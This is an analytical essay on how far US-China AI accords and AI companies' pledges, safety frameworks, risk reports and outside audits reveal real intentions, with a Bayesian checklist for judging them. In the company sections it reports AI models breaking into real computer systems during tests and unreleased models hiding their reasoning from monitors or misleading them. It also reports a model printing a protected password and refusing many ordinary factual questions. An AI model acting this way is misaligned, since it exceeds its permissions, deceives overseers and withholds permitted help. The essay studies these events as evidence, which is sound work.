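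Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that the agreement appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In the published account, Xi said nothing about weapons. Xinhua presented human control as something Xi urged both countries to ensure, not as an agreement, although it did report that "the two sides agreed" on an action plan for the relationship.

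Several explanations fit. The leaders may have made the pledge in private and left their officials to draft it. Xi may have made a general remark about human control, which Bessent took to cover weapons. Or Beijing may have accepted the idea but preferred not to have it in writing. The public evidence cannot settle this, but the disagreement over "super intelligence" is a reason for caution about the American version. So is the contrast with Lima in 2024, when both governments published a narrower promise about nuclear weapons. The lack of a similar published promise on other weapons suggests that they agreed on less this time.

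Even if the pledge is exactly as Bessent described it, both sides could probably keep it without changing their plans. American military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. At the 2018 UN talks on autonomous weapons, China said it was worried about weapons that, among other things, operate without any human control from start to finish and cannot be switched off. An army could build a drone that picks its own targets, give its operators an off switch, and stay within both policies. A rival also could not easily check whether a person had approved each shot.

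The pledge might still do some good. Officers who object to a fully automatic weapon could cite their own leader's promise against it, much as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement on nuclear war weakened the position of people who planned for fighting one. But Reagan and Gorbachev published their statement jointly, and a Chinese officer can't cite an American television interview as his leader's promise.

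### What each side was doing meanwhile

The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China could already buy only older chips under licence, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres abroad. The new rule requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Bessent said China could buy nothing better than Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip and had ordered few of them because it was trying to develop its own.

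American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 8 September three US security agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, in an advisory about "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as standard practice. An unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

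In the same week, Bessent, who was about to lead the American side in the talks, said "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

Both armed forces are investing in autonomous weapons. Ten days after Bessent's interview about the pledge, an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would unite the department's work on drones and begin operating by October 2027 (DefenseScoop, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent warfare" was approaching, and at a parade in Beijing in September 2025 its armed forces displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater craft. Outsiders know less about how China organises this work, so a comparison based on what each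 government publishes may overstate the relative size of the American programme.

### Why competition alone does not show bad faith

These activities are consistent with sincere talks. The agreements cover a dialogue and an incident channel, and a government can carry out both honestly while competing as hard as it can. Neither government promised in September to sell chips to the other, stop copying models, or build fewer drones.

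Governments have reason to fear a rival with better AI whether they intend to honour the incident channel or hide their incidents, so both kinds will restrict chips or develop their own. Suppose 90% of honest governments and 95% of dishonest ones would restrict a rival's access to chips. A government that was 60% confident in its rival's honesty should be 59% confident after seeing the restrictions, which don't concern anything the rival promised. Perhaps 5% of honest governments and 50% of dishonest ones would conceal an attack by one of their own models after promising to report such incidents. Discovering that the rival had done this should instead lower the government's confidence from 60% to about 13%.

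The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking named a forbidden activity, so when American prosecutors charged people working with China's security ministry, the charges were evidence about whether China had kept its word. The 2026 texts don't cover distillation, and the accused are companies, which may or may not have acted with official encouragement. American officials would need to get a promise about distillation before it could count as a test of good faith.

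The chip rules also suggest that Washington has not been falsely reassured. Whatever American officials think of Xi's sincerity, they strengthened this major precaution in the week of the summit. Bessent said the US lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China's effort to build its own chips is a similar precaution, since it reduces a dependence that the United States could exploit.

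Competition does affect how well the talks can work. An official who believes that losing the race would make everything else irrelevant will be very reluctant to report an embarrassing incident if doing so would help the rival catch up. Even a government that joined the channel sincerely could find reasons to keep quiet, so the race is a reason to expect less from voluntary reporting.

### Talking before trust, or claiming safety while racing?

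Supporters of the talks argue that rivals need regular contact most when they don't trust each other. Xiao wants practical cooperation alongside competition, and Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. After the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management could make stability less dependent on the two leaders' friendship, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

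The yearly reviews under the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement kept working after relations soured in 1980. By comparison, the US–China AI talks have barely started. There has been one confirmed meeting since Geneva, and the two governments have no list of forbidden acts to discuss like the one the navies had.

Sceptics reply that a vague accord is most useful to leaders who don't intend to slow down. When voters worry about AI, these leaders can point to a dialogue, a channel and a pledge without having to change anything. Much of the evidence fits this. Bessent presented an unpublished promise as a major achievement. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting Trump rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as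 Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump had also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi's calls for safety and human control didn't require him to change anything either, and Beijing has also refused to slow down.

The sceptics' case is weak if they mean that either government is trying to lull the other, since an American government with that aim would be unlikely to have its chief negotiator announce that nothing matters except winning. They have a stronger case if they mean that the talks reassure the public, legislators and smaller countries, who see the headline about human control and have no intelligence agencies to tell them how little supports it. If these groups asked for fewer safeguards as a result,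 the talks would have given false reassurance even though neither Washington nor Beijing had been fooled.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The channel could prevent an accident even if both leaders agreed to it for the publicity, as long as someone staffs it and answers. The pledge on military AI, however, is useful mainly as a commitment that others can quote, and nobody can quote it yet. Trump and Xi will meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their governments have already agreed to write an action plan for the relationship. If both sides accept the pledge as Bessent described it, they could easily add a sentence stating it to that plan.

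## What do AI companies' shared safety statements reveal?

AI companies address their safety statements to the public and, indirectly, to one another. A company that suspects its competitors of cutting corners has a reason to do the same, so a statement that rivals could believe might ease the race between them. Since 2023 companies have signed joint pledges, written their own rules, reported on the risks of their models and tested a rival's products. In 2026 some of their leaders called for the whole industry to slow down. A careless company could easily do most of this, so the best evidence comes from outsiders who can inspect a company from the inside and publish what they find.

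### The White House pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to let outsiders attack their models to find flaws, to protect the models' weights, and to report what the models could and couldn't do, but the White House set up no way to check whether they kept these promises.

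Two years later Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from outside whether companies had kept their commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores each. They agreed on about three-quarters and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%.

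Some promises were much easier to keep than others, so the totals can mislead:

| Promise | Companies that showed they kept it, out of 16 | What this reveals about a company |
|---|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 | Very little, since companies advertise this anyway |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 | Very little, since membership of one government consortium was enough |
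| Share information about risks in such a forum | 7 | Something, depending on what it shared |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 | More, since officials could examine the models |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Unclear, since others may keep theirs secret |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also prints an average of 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the companies' individual scores.)

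A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company might have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. Other scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents abuse material from being detected.

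We also can't tell from the scores whether signing changed how any company behaved. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, but the members may have been doing the work already. The same problem makes it hard to judge whether hotlines calm rivalries. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a pledge, companies report what they have done about each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway.

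### Safety frameworks that came late or changed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own rules for testing its models and responding if they prove dangerous. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

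Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready by then. It set a May deadline for the final version and missed it by about three months. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published its system card, which Google calls a model card, about three weeks later. The delay was short, but the public was already using the model.

Companies have also loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic later went further. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic who campaigns on AI safety, that the third version of Anthropic's framework abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,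 defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

A company may be honest in making its promise of restraint depend on what rivals do, since stopping alone might just let a careless company take the lead. Such a promise can even encourage restraint if each company can see that the others are keeping theirs. But companies can't see what their rivals do with unreleased models, so each can assume the worst and use that as an excuse not to hold back.

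A company will talk about flexibility whether it is changing a bad rule or an inconvenient one, so the timing of the change is more revealing than the explanation. A change is more suspicious when a model is about to cross the limit than when it comes years before any model gets near it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. The updated thresholds may be better than the old ones, but Anthropic both sets them and decides whether its own models have crossed them.

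Staffing can change too. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dispersed its "preparedness" team among other groups. OpenAI replied that it hadn't disbanded the team and that the people leading this work all reported to its head of safety. Both accounts may describe the same arrangement, and outsiders can't tell from an organisation chart whether it catches more problems than the old one.

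### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on the same day in August. Each relaxed some of its safeguards so the tests would work. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to trick them into breaking their rules. In one test Claude Opus 4 identified a prompt as an attempt to extract a password, but still printed the password. Claude also refused as many as 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy, which avoided some errors but made it less useful.

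According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, but found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

Testing a rival's models is more informative than a joint pledge because a competitor has no commercial reason to hide the other's faults. Each company also had to accept that its rival would publish embarrassing examples. But both tested only models that were already on sale, which anyone could have tested, though perhaps not with the safeguards relaxed. OpenAI had replaced its models with GPT-5 before the results came out. A company hiding a dangerous unreleased model could have taken part without fear of its rival finding it. OpenAI also warned against sweeping conclusions, because each company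 knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them.

### What a risk report is worth

Since 2025 Anthropic has published step-by-step arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of a model's own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published it alongside a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks.

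Outside review has already had some effect. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's next report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version as a result.

Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and less comforting than the earlier ones. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, ai.rud.is (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other admissions, including a case in which nobody was monitoring unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and argues that Anthropic didn't have to share such alarming facts.

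Admissions like these are better evidence than praise, because a company that wanted only to look safe would have left them out. They raise confidence in Anthropic's honesty but lower confidence that its models are under control, and a reader who is reassured by the honesty could easily worry too little about the models. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which adds little independent evidence.

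In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the misalignment risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone who read only the published report would have been somewhat too reassured.

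A safety verdict that depends on a model's limited abilities, rather than on strong safeguards, will stop holding as models become more capable. METR's agreement covers the models of July 2026, and it should give less reassurance with each more capable model, even if nobody at Anthropic becomes less honest or less careful.

METR reached a similar conclusion about the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

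### How independent are the outside reviewers?

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut parts of it. Anthropic asked for minor wording changes and removed nothing. But when a company can veto reviews, readers can't be sure whether it has blocked others.

The terms improved that month. In September 2026 Amodei called in an essay for every leading developer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and promised that Anthropic would do so without waiting for the others. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six people at the evaluator METR employee-level access"). It also gave up any veto over the risk analysis they publish. Anthropic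 kept its promise within weeks, which counts in its favour.

METR had greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and METR described the missing evidence in general terms, but the public still has to trust METR's judgment on the points that matter most.

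Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this trust is misplaced. METR is small, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees and work in the same building as some of them. An accountant with such ties might not be allowed to audit the company. These are good reasons to want other reviewers too, preferably ones whose access a company can't revoke. But METR published its doubts, which a reviewer trying to please Anthropic would hardly have done, so the ties don't make its findings worthless.

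Outside scrutiny has also led a company to find incidents it had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of model tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. While gathering records to send to METR in August, it found some that its search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a second search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might have found the fourth incident without METR, but it looked again because it had to hand over the records.

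Outside evaluators sometimes report an incident before the developer does. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 attempts the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had blamed the incidents it found itself on a misconfiguration in which models were told they had no internet access when they did. In this test, the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

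Google, Meta and OpenAI have also let outsiders in. They joined Anthropic in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. When the same reviewer examines all four rivals, each can learn something about the others without sharing its own secrets with them.

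### Calls to slow down, and stronger models in reserve

Amodei's September essay argued for pacing the development of the most powerful AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. These calls may be sincere, but they don't show that a company would accept limits, since any company can ask for a limit that it expects nobody to impose. A company in the lead would also benefit if every company stopped where it is.

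A company slowing down on its own is more convincing than a shared statement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training that year to improve safety. To judge these reports, outsiders would need to know how much the companies slowed and which training they continued. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' claims are generally too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can than vouch for the claims.

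According to Mowshowitz, Calvin's complaints about Anthropic include $500 billion in deals for computing power and a team designing its own chips. Amodei answered that this was ordinary business that predated the call to slow down. Neither the spending nor the American and Chinese governments' competition over chips proves bad faith. But the spending would leave Anthropic well placed to race if nobody agreed to slow down, and its rivals will notice that.

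In reply, Amodei listed sacrifices such as strict filters on biology questions, a delayed release of Mythos, and support for export controls on AI chips. Some of these reveal more than others. The filters annoy paying customers, so a careless company would avoid them. But export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so a purely selfish company might support them too.

People inside the companies have given the strongest reason to doubt that public statements describe the whole situation. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people who knew of the internal debates. They said both companies had models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and had proved difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some staff thought researchers could solve this, while others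 wanted to stop training new models. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

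Many of these anonymous people will have heard the same stories from one another, so their accounts overlap. A rumour that a model is too powerful to sell is also good advertising. But public evidence supports parts of the account. Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and in July unreleased OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

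The report weakens METR's reassurance without contradicting it. METR judged the July models low-risk mainly because they weren't capable enough to be dangerous. Four months later, employees were worried because the newest models were far more capable.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can correct a misleading statement only if they can speak without losing their jobs, so outsiders paid attention when OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings.

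OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details. The researchers said the company had put its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

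Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements, because a company would describe the matter much as OpenAI did whether it had caught staff leaking trade secrets or wanted to punish them for inconvenient candour. A court ruling, or an account from METR of what Korbak told it, would be better evidence.

The dismissals could make OpenAI's later statements harder to interpret, whichever account is true. The three said they feared that the company's communications about their firing had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If staff are now afraid to share information with evaluators, outsiders will be able to infer less than before from a lack of complaints about the next model.

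### Fines, deadlines and audits

Some US state laws now attach penalties to what AI companies say. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who report dangers. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

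That fine is small, since even the smallest company the New York law covers earns more than $1 million on an average day. A developer might pay it rather than admit to something that would ruin a product launch. The laws probably deter companies more by making lies easier to expose than by fining them. An employee who knows about an unreported incident can tell an official with the power to investigate, and a missed deadline is a definite breach, unlike a failure to keep a vague pledge to "share information".

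*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. A company can end a voluntary arrangement with an evaluator if it dislikes the findings, but it would have to break the law to avoid these audits. Their value will depend on who the auditors are and whether the public sees any details beyond a certificate.

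Penalties can also make companies promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" for California's law, and Calvin complained that it was weaker than the company's main policy and contained nothing binding about models used only inside the company. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility. A company has good reason to put only its minimum promises in the document a prosecutor will read, and its more ambitious ones in a document it can change. A rival should give more weight to the first document, even if its promises are modest.

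### What competition law lets rivals say

Companies that wanted to reassure one another fully would have to exchange details that competitors usually keep secret. Cotra writes that sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is very hard, legally and socially, and that attempts to do so have proved difficult. Researchers at one company learn about another's safety methods mostly from its public reports, which rarely give enough detail to copy those methods.

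American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, because buyers then pay more for less. An agreement to delay stronger AI models could look very similar, whatever its purpose. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

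The legal risk depends on what the companies discuss. Describing a way to detect a cheating model, or warning others about a security flaw, helps everybody and reveals little about business plans. Telling a rival how much computing power the next model will use, or when it will go on sale, comes much closer to what cartels do. But a company would need this information to tell whether its rivals were really slowing down.

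A company that didn't want to slow down could use antitrust law as an excuse, and it would sound just like a company that did want to but had cautious lawyers. Clear rules would help to tell them apart, since a company that still refused to talk after the government had declared a particular exchange lawful would need a different explanation. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts the business group consulted opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

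Instead, an evaluator such as METR or a government institute could examine each company's training plans in private and publish only whether the company had kept to a limit it had announced. Rivals would not see one another's plans, but the companies would still need legal advice if they had agreed on the limit together. A limit set by law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its competitors.

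## How can you judge whether a measure carries real information?

A receiver can judge measures as different as a hotline, a summit pledge and an auditor's report on an AI company by asking the same six questions. Each question is based on signaling theory or the historical record.

### Six criteria

1. Would an insincere rival do this as readily? If so, the act says nothing about sincerity, because the receiver would have seen it either way.
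2. Does the measure cover the activity that the receiver fears? A government can behave well at sea while it breaks a ban on germ weapons, so good conduct in one area is weak evidence about another.
3. Can the receiver check it without the rival's word? A cheat can fill in a declaration just as neatly as an honest government.
4. Will it still bind when the rival is stronger or has new leaders? A penalty that deters a weak state may be trivial to a strong one, and new leaders may not share their predecessors' aims.
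5. Do both sides use it routinely, and do they keep using it under strain? Frequent use gives the receiver many chances to notice a breach, and a measure that works only in good times will fail when it matters most.
6. Do independent signs agree with it? Several friendly acts that one office arranged count as roughly one, while evidence that the rival doesn't control can expose a lie.

If a measure doesn't cover the feared activity, good answers to the other questions can't make up for it. The yearly reviews between the American and Russian navies do well on checking and routine use, but they had no bearing on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Such a measure may still be worth having because it prevents accidents.

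It can be hard to tell what a promise covers because the sender describes its own motives. Yoder's example is Nazi Germany, which reassured the Allies in the 1930s by claiming it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans. If that had been true, Germany would have had no reason to take land where few Germans lived. Its occupation of Prague in March 1939 showed the claim was false, but by then Czechoslovakia had lost its border fortifications under the Munich agreement. A receiver can ask what a rival would never do if its stated motive were real, and avoid giving up anything vital before events have tested that motive.

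Yoder also distinguishes joining an international institution from helping to build one. A state that wants to rewrite the rules may well join, so funding the institution's work is a better sign of good faith. In AI, sending a delegation to a dialogue is like joining, while supplying staff, test results and records of past incidents is closer to building. However, weaker states often let others pay even when they like the institution, so a failure to contribute is only weak evidence of bad faith.

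New leaders can end a measure without breaking any promise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the channel behind the 2024 Geneva talks on AI did not survive the change of American administration. A receiver should ask which office will run a measure and whether that office is likely to exist after the next election.

### A procedure

Suppose a government fears that its rival is building AI that could shut down its power grid, and the rival has just promised not to. The government starts out 60% confident that the rival is complying. (All the figures are invented.)

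1. Name the feared activity. The government should write down something specific, such as "training a model to break into the grid's control systems". "Hostile intentions" is too vague, because almost any friendly act would seem relevant to it.

2. List what a concealing rival would do. It would probably make the promise, host a conference on grid safety and show visitors its civilian laboratories, while a contractor did the forbidden work and called it defence research. The officials who negotiated the promise may find this list hard to write, so somebody else should do it. CSET recommends including signals in tabletop exercises, in which officials act out a crisis, and one team could play the concealing government.

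3. Estimate the likelihood ratio. The rival invites foreign experts to its civilian laboratories. The government guesses that 60% of complying rivals would do this and 50% of concealing ones, a ratio of 1.2, so its confidence rises to 64%. It should write down these guesses before the visit, since a warm welcome can make an invitation seem more significant than it is.

4. Look for outside evidence. The government's own engineers search the grid's networks for a year and find no new attempts to map the control systems. If 90% of complying rivals would leave no such traces, and 60% of concealing ones, the ratio is 1.5 and confidence rises to 73%.

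5. Decide which precautions to keep. A precaution is worth keeping if

   chance that the rival is concealing × harm the precaution would then prevent > cost of the precaution

Extra monitoring of the control systems costs $50 million a year and would prevent $2 billion of damage if the rival is concealing. At the current 27% chance of concealment, its expected benefit is $540 million, so the government should keep it. A ban on the rival's electrical equipment costs $300 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of damage. Its expected benefit was $400 million when the chance of concealment was 40% but is now only $270 million, so the government can lift it.

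6. Set a date to review. If a complying rival has a 15% chance each year of changing its aims, then without new evidence the government's confidence falls from 73% to 62% in a year. The ban would be worth $380 million again, so the government should either get fresh evidence or bring the ban back. It should review sooner if the rival changes leaders or its AI becomes much more capable.

The formula leaves out two things. Some precautions, such as a team of analysts who know the rival's language and institutions, take years to rebuild, so a government should give these up last. Others frighten the rival and may lead it to arm faster, which is a drawback of keeping them.

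### Verdicts on five AI measures

The likelihood ratios in this table are guesses about how much adopting each measure reveals. A reader who disagrees with one can change it and see whether the verdict changes.

| Measure | Feared activity | How much it reveals | Main reason | What would make it more informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Hiding a dangerous AI incident, or passing off an attack as an accident | Very little so far (ratio about 1.1) | A government that planned to stay silent could agree to it, since nobody has published what it must report | A list of reportable events, monthly tests and a duty to answer questions |
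| Pledge on military AI | Weapons that choose and attack targets alone | Almost nothing (about 1) | The governments have published no joint text, and neither could easily see a breach | A joint text, with zones closed to autonomous weapons that patrols could watch |
| Joint company statement | Secretly racing ahead with unsafe models | Very little (about 1.1) | A careless company loses nothing by signing | A limit on computing for each company, which an outside evaluator confirms |
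| Safety framework with an outside audit | Hiding a dangerous model or weak safeguards | A moderate amount (about 2.5) | A careless company has more to fear from auditors, but may control what they publish | Auditors whom the company can't dismiss, and a new audit for each stronger model |
| Data-centre inspection (hypothetical) | Forbidden training | A lot about the site (about 6), little about hidden ones | A cheat risks exposure, but could move the work elsewhere | Inspectors who choose the sites, with chip tracing to look for undeclared ones |

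Press coverage can make the incident channel seem more advanced than it is. The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) called it a "nuclear-hotline-style" channel, but neither government has said who will staff it. China's past conduct is another reason for the low ratio. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) shows that Beijing has repeatedly negotiated crisis lines after one crisis and then seldom used them in the next. When a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone in 2016, its crew acknowledged the Americans' radio messages and then ignored them. During House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, neither the American defence secretary nor the country's top general could reach his Chinese counterpart. China's agreement to a channel is therefore weak evidence even that it will answer.

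In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for reporting incidents and review each incident afterwards. The definitions would probably help most, because they would settle what each side has to report. The reviews would also help, because each government could compare the other's explanation with its own records.

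Godek and Elmgren base their design partly on the 1998 US–China agreement to consult on safety at sea, which they take as evidence that the two countries can sustain narrow, regular talks. That agreement lasted but didn't prevent the 2001 collision near Hainan, so a record of regular meetings is not enough. A former American diplomat writes in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier AI talks turned into airings of grievances or were disrupted by unrelated disputes. A fixed agenda of recent incidents might make that less likely.

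The pledge on military AI does worst because it fails almost every test. Proving that a person approved each shot is probably impossible, but a rival could check a smaller promise to keep autonomous weapons out of a particular zone. For example, if two navies agreed to keep autonomous armed drones out of a strait, each could look for unfamiliar craft there, though it might have to capture one to be sure nobody was steering it.

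Company leaders have themselves sometimes pointed out the weakness of joint statements. According to a column that Jewish World Review reprinted in September 2026, Anthropic thought slowing down would probably be good but that a pause would be extremely hard to enforce. The column also cites a finding by Concordia, an AI safety organisation, that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year. Publishing such results would be a modest but real step for the other five. They may not have done so because their customers didn't ask, so the missing results don't show that their models are unsafe.

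The ratio for outside audits assumes that half of careful companies would volunteer for one, compared with a fifth of careless ones. That ratio would change once a law made audits compulsory, as Illinois's will from 2028, because accepting an audit would no longer distinguish careful companies from careless ones. The public would then have to learn from what the auditors found. A compulsory audit that produces only a certificate could therefore be less informative than a voluntary one with a frank report.

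### Do the criteria fit past cases?

An American official who applied the criteria to the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 would have seen that an ambitious Soviet Union had as much reason to sign as a peaceful one, but also that crews could spot breaches themselves and would have chances to do so every week. It would have made sense to rely on the agreement to prevent collisions but to infer little from it about Soviet aims. Consistent with this, harassment at sea eased while both fleets kept competing.

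The Stockholm rules of 1986 would have scored better because an attacker would find it harder to accept inspection on demand. Applying the criteria would also have exposed the exemption for alert exercises, which the later Vienna rules kept and Russia used near Ukraine. But nobody in 1986 could have known whether the rules would survive a leader less friendly than Gorbachev.

The Biological Weapons Convention carried little information about its members' intentions from the start, because it allowed research that looked much like the forbidden work and gave nobody a right to inspect. The Soviet signature should have done little to change anyone's view of Soviet intentions, and the Soviet Union was in fact cheating throughout.

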